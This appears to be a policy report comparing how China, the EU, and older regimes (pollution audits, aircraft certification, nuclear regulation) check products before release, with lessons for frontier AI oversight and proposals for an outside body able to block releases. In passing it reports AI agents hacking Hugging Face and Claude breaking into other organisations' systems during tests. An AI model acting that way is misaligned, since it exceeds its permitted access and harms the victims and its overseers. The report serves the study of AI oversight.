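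None of them specifically covers helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into computers or escaping human control. Some answers about weapons might count as promoting terrorism or endangering national security. But a 10% failure rate, which may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, is far too high for instructions that could kill thousands of people. Question banks are also a poor test of agents. The agents that hacked Hugging Face used a long series of actions, and a model capable of that could still give acceptable answers to all 2,000 questions.

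Suppose the hypothetical model with a 1% chance of a $1,000bn disaster went through Beijing's two-month process. The delay would cost society about $670m and would be worthwhile only if the review removed at least 7% of the risk. A review that does not look for the risk will probably remove much less of it.

China's police have criticised the narrow focus too. On 6 December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security reported that more than 60% of the companies it had inspected, in a review of filed and registered services, had problems with the sources, labelling or use of their training data, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. The bureau said that most operators still concentrated on reducing wrong statements in model outputs and lacked verifiable controls over outputs and data. It also said that filing is a condition of entry and does not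 prove that a service is safe.

The police are a useful second check because their priorities differ from the CAC's. They reported weaknesses that let attackers extract passwords and personal data, which a test of political answers would not reveal. But both bodies answer to the same leadership, and an approver tends to test for the failures that would get it into trouble. The CAC, as an internet censor, probably considers a chatbot that mocks the Communist Party more urgent than an accident inside a developer's laboratory.

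### Internal use and open weights

The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer can therefore use a powerful model in its own research without filing it. Draft ethics rules from August 2025 would apply earlier. They would require a second review by experts for research on highly autonomous decision-making systems, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*.

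The filing requirement also appears not to cover publishing a model's weights, because that is not in itself a service to the public. Anyone who used the weights to run a public chatbot in China would still have to file the chatbot.

Export law gives the Commerce Ministry a separate check on open weights. In October 2026 it and the science ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies and promised a simpler procedure for open-source ones. A week later, state media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to publish models openly and license them abroad, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. These controls are meant to keep valuable technology in China and do not test whether a model is dangerous.

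### Why the AI Act has no approval step

The EU's AI Act is modelled on European product safety law, in which the maker is responsible for meeting the rules and the authorities mostly check afterwards. Some products need an outside certificate before they can be sold, but a certifier has to know what the product is for. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and there is no settled method for showing that such a model is safe. During the negotiations in 2023, France, Germany and Italy also argued for letting developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

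The Act puts extra duties on providers (usually the developers) of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will, but does not have to wait for a reply.

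Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The provider does all this itself and decides whether the results are good enough for release.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The requirement for an outside evaluator comes from the Code of Practice, not from Article 55. Independent experts drafted the Code, and providers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk. The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A company that has not signed must show compliance in another way.

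Appendix 3.5 of the Code tells signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. The evaluators should get adequate access, for example to a model's chain of thought and to a version with the fewest safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). There are two exceptions:

- The model is similarly safe to another model that has already been through the Code's process.
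- The provider cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

The exception for similar models makes sense for a minor update. It is riskier when the comparison relies on benchmark scores, because two models can both get full marks and still differ in dangerous ways. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly got full marks on Anthropic's autonomy tests.

The exception for unavailable evaluators reflects a real shortage, but providers have some influence over whether evaluators are available to them. Good evaluators may turn down a provider that offers terms as tight as the four days SecureBio had with Astra, and the provider could then claim the exception. The Commission could discourage this by publishing how often each company uses the exception and what terms the company had offered.

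In an interview in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the AI Act requires very capable models to be tested by external experts. Her description goes further than Article 55, though a company that has signed the Code has weak grounds to object. Even under the Code, the provider picks the evaluator, and a bad result does not automatically block a release.

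### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Providers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them for the first year. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that by May 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos without getting access to it. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model.

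Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand information and evaluate a model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also request that a provider reduce a model's risks, restrict its sale, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20bn, 3% is $600m, less than a third of what the hypothetical model earns its developer. A fine of that size would matter to a company, but might not make it give up a very profitable release.

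The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how an evaluation works:

- The Office can ask for a model's weights, its source code, the computers it runs on and any access that the provider's own employees have.
- It can make the provider switch off logging, so that the provider cannot see the test questions and train on them.
- It can appoint independent experts, after considering whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months.
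- The provider can object to an expert but has no veto.

On paper, this is better access than any outside evaluator has at OpenAI or Anthropic. The independence test may be awkward to apply, because the Office would have to weigh METR's agreements with both companies, and Apollo's and Transluce's with OpenAI, before appointing them. It could still appoint them despite these agreements. The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts.

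Under the same regulation, the Commission can keep a model off the market in urgent cases, before it opens formal proceedings. This is the nearest thing in EU law to a veto over a frontier model. The Commission can use this power only if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the Act. The power would be harder to use against a dangerous model whose provider had complied with the Act.

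The power to block a model may not survive a legal challenge. The Commission based the regulation on clauses of the Act that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines, and a provider could argue that blocking a model goes well beyond procedure. Howard Lutnick's critics made a similar argument when they said he had stretched export law to switch off Fable 5.

### The first four months of enforcement

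The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked leading developers how they protect their models from theft and monitor them after release. It also asked what access they give external evaluators and how they follow up those evaluators' safety recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

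Asking about follow-up was a good choice, because ignoring a recommendation is riskier for developers who know that a regulator will later ask what they did about it.

On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's accidents, which included the attack on Hugging Face and three cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error by Irregular, an outside testing partner, had given Claude real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Outside testing can therefore create its own risks, and a rule that requires more of it should also cover the evaluators' security.

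Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Office wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which of them were in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

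Both companies had replied by 24 November. In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission has not announced any fines or model restrictions.

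The European Commission has deliberately started slowly. It prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and describes its formal powers as a backup in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Dialogue may get more candid answers than a threat would. An investigation could also provoke the Trump administration, which accuses the EU of singling out American technology companies, so the Commission has political as well as legal reasons to hesitate.

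The main legal question is whether the Act applies to the accidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers disagree about whether this exemption covers the accidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A Commission official said the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would once a model got out and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

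Article 55 partly supports the official's reading, because it covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. But under that reading, the law would apply only after containment had failed. If a court rejects the reading, the EU will have little control over internal use, where the worst known accidents began.

### Notified bodies

The AI Act is stricter about some narrower products. It treats certain AI systems as high-risk because of their purpose, such as screening job applicants or helping to operate a medical device. A few of these need a certificate from a notified body before they can go on sale. Notified bodies are independent organisations, often private companies, that a national government has authorised to check products against EU rules.

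Under EU medical device law, a company that builds software to recommend insulin doses would normally have to hire a notified body to examine its technical documents and quality management system. Without the notified body's certificate, the company cannot give the software a CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules. The notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the software no longer complies.

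Unlike METR and Apollo, a notified body can therefore stop a release, and it can do so before the public is exposed. But the company being assessed chooses the notified body and pays its fees, as with the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers. The AI Act does require notified bodies to be independent of the companies they assess and of those companies' competitors.

Most high-risk systems do not need to be assessed by a notified body. The maker of a recruitment tool, for instance, does its own assessment and signs a declaration that the tool complies. National authorities can restrict or withdraw a system if its maker does not correct faults such as a false declaration, as the European Commission's *Article 83* explains.

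The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Medical devices already need certificates under their own law.

Insulin software needs an outside certificate, but a frontier model does not. A certifier can check insulin software against a standard because it has one job and doctors broadly agree on what a wrong dose is. Nobody has written an equivalent standard for a model that can do almost anything. That is a good reason not to copy the whole notified body system, but it does not rule out a narrower certificate, such as one confirming that a developer has secured its weights and tested its containment.

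### What each system can stop, and when

| | China's filing system | EU supervision of general-purpose models | EU notified bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The provider, with checks by regulators | The provider and its chosen evaluators; the AI Office if it decides to | The maker, then the notified body |
| Who must agree before release | The CAC | Nobody | The notified body |
| What the authority can stop | A service to the public in China | A model's sale in the EU | One product, by refusing or withdrawing its certificate |
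| When it can act | Before launch and afterwards | Usually afterwards; before launch in urgent cases | Before sale and afterwards |
| Internal use | Exempt | Disputed | Generally not covered |
| Main concern | Political and other forbidden content | Systemic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Whether the product is safe for its stated purpose |

The hypothetical model with a 1% chance of disaster would probably get through both systems. In China it would face a compulsory review that mostly covers other matters. In the EU, the provider would have to look for the relevant dangers but could then decide to release the model anyway. The AI Office could intervene if it learned of the risk in time and could show that the provider had probably broken the Act.

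Each system has a feature that would improve the other. China could add tests for severe risks to its existing approval step without creating a new institution. The EU already has rules aimed at severe risks, and could require providers to send external evaluators' reports to the AI Office a few weeks before a launch. The Office would then know which launches called for an urgent order, without having to approve every model.

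The AI Office may already have more time to act before a model's release than it uses. A model trained with 10²⁷ operations passes the EU's threshold when 1% of its training is complete, so the Commission should hear about it long before release. But if the Office does not apply the rules during testing, as the Commission official said, it will usually have to wait to apply them until the model is on the market, and by then the weights may be public.

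## Evidence from pollution audits, aircraft certification and nuclear regulation

Most of these AI arrangements are only months old, so it is too early to tell how well they work. Older industries offer better evidence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists changed who chose and paid pollution auditors and measured the effects. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after the US regulator had let Boeing's own employees do part of its certification work. Until Congress split it in 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

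### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories that could pollute heavily to hire outside auditors. An auditor visits each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a yearly report to the factory and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The scheme included safeguards against dishonest auditing. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a certificate that they had to renew every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificate for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as AI developers presumably would under the FRONTIER Act.

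Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a proper pollution audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees (then about $800). Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the required measurements.

### The experiment

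Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on an experiment in two industrial regions, covering all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit. For 2009 and 2010 they put 233 plants, chosen at random, into a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a small profit.
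- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors in that system had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. The auditors seem to have invented readings low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention.

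Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings in the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement in reporting did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Debate about AI evaluators often concerns their backgrounds and personal ties. Those matter, but the same people can behave quite differently when someone else hires them and checks their work.

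Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than plants in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). That estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Nearly all of the fall in pollution came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because honest reports changed what plants did mainly where the board was likely to act on them. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

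### Which part did the work?

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every plant in that system got all the parts together. There were too few plants to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some parts would work alone. Assigning auditors at random does not help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no back-checks can keep the extra money or take a bribe as well. If plants choose their own auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency still gets more business, even with some back-checks.

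When accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, the pollution they reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, after falling for a year. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realised that somebody might check those plants too. Neither comparison was randomised, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the package as a whole.

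The experiment is therefore good evidence for combining independent selection, adequate pay and repeat checks. It is much weaker evidence for paying AI verifiers from a common fund if developers still choose the verifiers or nobody repeats their work.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also ran a parallel trial that roughly doubled government inspections from two to four a year, which they described in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report for the study's funder. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in a preliminary analysis. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty. Adding evaluators inside AI companies could have little effect for the same reason.

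### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but needed the court's permission and did not introduce them until 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the new guidelines required both random assignment and double-checking of auditors' work. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reported that the board was assigning auditors at random and fixing their fees, but that officials were still reviewing the reports instead of sending experts to repeat the measurements. Two other states studied the scheme and kept a system in which firms certify their own compliance.

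India introduced national environmental audit rules in August 2025. They assign auditors at random and ban those with financial, family or past consulting ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises gaps in who has authority and what the public can see. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs repeat audits by regulators and pooled fees, so that companies do not pay their auditors directly.

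Governments have adopted parts of a package that the experiment tested only as a whole. Back-checks, which Gujarat left out, are probably the hardest part to sustain, since they need money and skilled staff every year and annoy the existing auditors. An AI law could easily have the same gap, with a strict rule on conflicts of interest but no budget for repeating tests.

### From factories to AI models

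The conflict of interest in pollution audits applies well to AI evaluation. Gujarat's auditors were licensed and qualified, and could serve a client only for a limited time, but they still wrote what the client wanted. The FRONTIER Act relies on some of the same safeguards.

Back-checks are harder to apply to AI evaluations than to pollution audits. They work for pollution because two competent people who test the same waste water should get similar numbers. A judgement that a model is dangerous doesn't rest on a comparable measurement, so it would be hard to pay AI evaluators for accuracy. Back-checks would work better for facts, such as whether a monitor was running or whether a test took five days.

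Random back-checks would also reveal less about an AI verifier, because it would do far fewer assessments. An audit team in Gujarat could take on 15 plants and visit each three times a year. If back-checkers repeated a fifth of those 45 visits, they would check the team about nine times a year, enough to show a pattern. If an AI verifier had three clients and reported on each twice a year, repeating a fifth of its six reports would mean about one check a year, with a 26% chance of none. With so few developers, a regulator should probably repeat part of every assessment instead of choosing a few at random.

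Random assignment would also need adjusting for AI. An auditor can learn how a textile plant works in a day, but an AI evaluator may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for such complex work. That saves time but gives evaluators and developers longer to become friendly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. The agency has never had enough engineers to check everything, so US law allows it to delegate some of the work to manufacturers' employees. At Boeing these employees, known as authorised representatives, checked designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing managed and paid them.

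The FAA certified the 737 MAX, an update of a design from the 1960s, in March 2017. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and the crews lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

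Democratic staff of a House committee investigated for 18 months and received about 600,000 pages of records. Their findings appear in the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Several concern information that did not reach the regulator:

- In 2013 an authorised representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid extra certification work and pilot training.
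- In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, the problems behind both crashes, but did not pass them on to the FAA.
- In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it to.

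The committee's staff blamed commercial pressure for much of this. Boeing was trying to catch up with the Airbus A320neo, and wanted to keep costs down and avoid delays. The pressure also affected the FAA, whose managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour on several of its designs. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% did not believe it would address safety concerns.

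A report by one party's staff deserves some caution, but the Transportation Department's Inspector General reached compatible conclusions. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. This second finding is perhaps the most worrying for AI, because the aircraft would have passed a check of whether everyone had followed the rules.

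### What the 2020 law changed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law kept delegation but put limits on it:

- Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical new design feature.
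- The FAA approves the individual representatives and gives them advisers at the agency whom they can contact directly.
- Supervisors at a manufacturer may not interfere with the representatives' work, and employees who report safety problems have legal protection.

These changes closely match the failures. A representative with the same concerns as the one in 2016 would now have someone at the FAA to report them to and some protection for reporting them.

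Carrying out the changes took longer. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* that the Inspector General still thought "much work remains" in February 2021. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, promised to push the FAA to apply the law "without delay" (House Transportation Committee, 2021). Three years later, an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing had reduced but not removed the opportunities to retaliate against its representatives. For example, managers could still affect the representatives' pay.

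In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because of a factory mistake. The FAA briefly grounded similar aircraft, then stopped Boeing from increasing production until October 2025, when the agency was satisfied with the company's quality control. A production limit is the sort of intermediate power that the FRONTIER Act lacks. It costs the company money every month without taking a useful product away from customers.

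### From aircraft to AI models

Boeing resembles an AI developer more than a textile plant does. Two companies dominate the market for large airliners, their engineers know more than the regulator's, and each is under pressure not to fall behind the other. Unlike Boeing's representatives, who had authority but little independence, METR's team at Anthropic is independent but has no authority.

Boeing presented MCAS as a small change to an existing system, and a manufacturer has good reason to do this if it brings lighter scrutiny. AI developers have a similar incentive under the EU's Code of Practice, which lets them skip outside evaluation of a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one. The lesson from MCAS is that someone other than the developer should decide what counts as similar.

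Flying became much safer over the two decades before these crashes, while manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work, so the case does not show that delegation always fails. Delegation probably works well for familiar parts that engineers know how to test, and badly for new features whose risks depend on untested assumptions. Much of what matters in a frontier model is new in this sense, so an AI regulator could not safely delegate as much as the FAA does.

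AI accidents may also be harder to notice, trace and learn from than aviation accidents. An airliner crash is impossible to hide, flight recorders help to explain it, and a regulator can find and ground every similar aircraft. After the second 737 MAX crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA, the authority closest to Boeing, did. Their power to ground it made up for the FAA's hesitation.

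Even in aviation, incident reports can leave out what the next crew needs to know. The day before the first crash, the same aircraft had the same fault. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew how to switch off the system, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warning messages but not that the crew had switched off the system, so the next crew did not know about this step. A rule requiring AI developers to report near misses would need to cover how staff regained control of the system as well as what went wrong.

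### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the wartime nuclear programme. A 1954 law let private companies own reactors and made the commission responsible both for encouraging nuclear power and for protecting the public from its dangers. The commissioners also ran the production of nuclear weapons.

The two civilian duties soon came into conflict. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The commission's own panel of safety experts advised that there was not enough evidence that it could run there without endangering the public. The commission approved construction anyway and declined to publish the advice. Congress responded the next year by making the panel permanent by law and requiring it to publish its reports on licence applications. In 1966 some of the reactor's fuel melted, but the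 public was not harmed.

In 1961 the commission tried to separate the roles internally by putting its regulatory staff under their own director, but the director reported to the same commissioners who promoted the industry. The regulators also depended on the commission's reactor development division for safety research, and that division cared more about building a new type of reactor.

This became a serious problem once companies began building much larger plants, whose safety depended on emergency cooling if a pipe broke. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, the emergency water failed to reach the model of the reactor core. In 1972 the commission began long public hearings on its cooling rules, where experts from its own laboratories questioned them. By then many people no longer trusted the commission to judge the safety of a technology it was promoting.

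The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons production to another agency. Distrust was one reason for the split. After the 1973 oil crisis, the government also wanted an agency that would develop all sorts of energy, and some supporters of nuclear power hoped a separate regulator would make the industry more credible.

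### Too lenient or too cautious?

Separation did not quickly change how the regulators thought. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was preoccupied with licensing plants and kept some of the old agency's attitude of promoting nuclear power. This is not surprising, since many of its staff had come from that agency.

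A later case suggests that the regulator could still put a company's finances first. In 2001 its staff, worried about cracks in the lids of certain reactors, prepared to order the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. They then agreed to let it run until February. Workers later found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the reactor's high-pressure water. The regulator's Inspector General concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely to reduce the owner's losses, though the regulator's chairman disputed this.

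Other critics think the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is far too cautious. They point out that very few new reactors have started up after completing its full licensing process. In 2024 Congress told the commission to adopt a mission statement committing it to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and criticised it for trying to prevent remote risks regardless of the consequences.

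It is hard to tell how much of the industry's decline was the regulator's fault. Orders for new plants collapsed in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected and borrowing was expensive. The licence review for Vogtle 3, a reactor in Georgia, took about four years, from 2008 to 2012. Construction took eleven years, and commercial operation began in 2023. Poor planning and a contractor's bankruptcy contributed heavily to the long construction delays. But safety rules can also make construction slower and more expensive, so the length of the review understates their effect.

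The accusations of leniency and excessive caution can both be right. Closing a working plant immediately hurts an identifiable company, while refusing or delaying a new design mostly hurts people who never learn what they missed. A regulator that wants to avoid complaints may therefore be too lenient with existing plants and too cautious about new designs. An AI regulator could do the same, holding up unfamiliar models from small developers while hesitating to withdraw one that hundreds of millions of people already use.

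The split may also have encouraged caution by moving responsibility for the benefits of nuclear power to another agency. The regulator had to ensure adequate protection from radiation, but got no credit if a nuclear plant replaced a coal plant whose smoke was killing people. The hypothetical approver that counts a model's benefits as zero makes the same mistake. One remedy is to tell the regulator to weigh the benefits, as H.R. 9925 does for its verifiers, without making it responsible for the industry's success.

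### From reactors to AI models

Like the old nuclear commission, the Trump administration has a conflict of interest, because it wants American AI companies to lead the world and has also restricted their models. The nuclear case suggests that putting testers in a separate office is not enough if they report to the same people as the promoters. CAISI's leaders would be in that position at the White House.

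A separate agency can also come under political control. The 1974 law lets a president remove a nuclear commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed commissioner Christopher Hanson without citing any of these grounds.

Nuclear regulation also shows that a company can pay for its own oversight without controlling it. The industry covers most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget through compulsory fees, but a company that dislikes the agency's findings cannot switch to another regulator. The agency has resident inspectors at each plant, who normally have to leave that plant after seven years. They resemble METR's team at Anthropic, but the agency can shut the plant down.

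An AI regulator would start with much less expertise than the nuclear regulator did. The Atomic Energy Commission had trained inspectors and access to national laboratories, and Congress stated in the 1974 law that both of its successors should have adequate resources. Splitting off an office as small as CAISI would make it formally more independent, but would not give it the staff or computers to question a developer's results.

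### Where AI differs from all three

| | Pollution audits | Large airliners | Nuclear plants | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What checkers measure | Concentrations of known pollutants | Performance against detailed technical rules | Design and operation against detailed technical rules | Abilities and behaviour, with few agreed standards |
| How many companies | Hundreds of plants | Two dominant manufacturers | Dozens of operators worldwide | Perhaps six to ten of the largest developers |
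| How fast the product changes | Over years | More than five years to develop the 737 MAX | 15 years from application to operation for Vogtle 3 | Within months |
| What an authority can stop | One plant | Every aircraft of a type | One reactor | A model on the developer's computers, but not copies of public weights |

Speed is probably the most important difference between AI and these industries. Vogtle 3's four-year review took up about a quarter of the time needed to get the reactor running. At the pace Anthropic set in 2026, even a three-month review of a model could finish after its successor was ready. The back-checkers in Gujarat could return to a plant a week or two later and expect much the same machinery, but an AI audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the model and the software around it, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*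 (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

This is a good reason to copy the parts of older systems that check a company continuously, such as resident inspectors and limits on production, rather than those that examine one finished product at length. A developer's security, monitoring and decision-making practices change more slowly than its models, so findings about these practices should stay valid for longer. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic checks of these practices with automatic monitoring of whatever changes quickly. They also want each finding to be issued with the conditions it depends on, and to lapse when those no longer hold. An evaluator's approval would then expire if, for example, the developer gave the model new tools or switched off a monitor.

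## Proposals for an outside body with power to stop a release

Between June and October 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a think tank and a group of academics each proposed giving an outside body the power to stop the release of frontier models, similar to the FAA's power over new aircraft. OpenAI proposed a compulsory test but would leave the release decision to the developer.

### OpenAI's test without a veto

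OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, annotates it clause by clause. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it had enough staff and equipment. It could recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, for example because it was short of staff, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

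This goes further than the testing agreements of May 2026, because a developer could not refuse the test. But Khan points out that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. A dangerous model could go on sale because the evaluators were too busy to test it. OpenAI's proposal would keep developers liable for severe harm, which gives them a reason to take CAISI's advice, but holding them liable after a catastrophe would not undo it.

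### Four designs with a veto

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (10 June), Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. His proposal would require qualified third parties to test each model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

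The details in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) are more cautious. A developer would not need permission to launch a model. Instead, a government agency would read the reports that developers and their evaluators publish, and could act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer did not complete and publish a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
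- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic presents these as options and suggests legislators might start with the milder ones.

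The best idea in Anthropic's framework is to count a rushed evaluation as a violation. OpenAI gave SecureBio four days to test Astra, a fifth of the recommended minimum. Under Anthropic's rule, an agency could have held up OpenAI's next model until the company arranged a proper test. The weakness is that the evaluator would mainly review a risk report that the developer publishes every six months, so a new model could be on sale before any outsider had examined it.

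Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July) proposes a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms, is funded by them and is overseen by the government. Developers would at first share models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. Hassabis does not specify who would decide that the tests were good enough, so the voluntary stage could last a long time.

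Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that most of the proposed watchdog's board would be independent and that Hassabis hoped to have it running before the end of 2026. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reported that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. The accord that the big developers signed with President Trump in September relies instead on outside auditors for each company.

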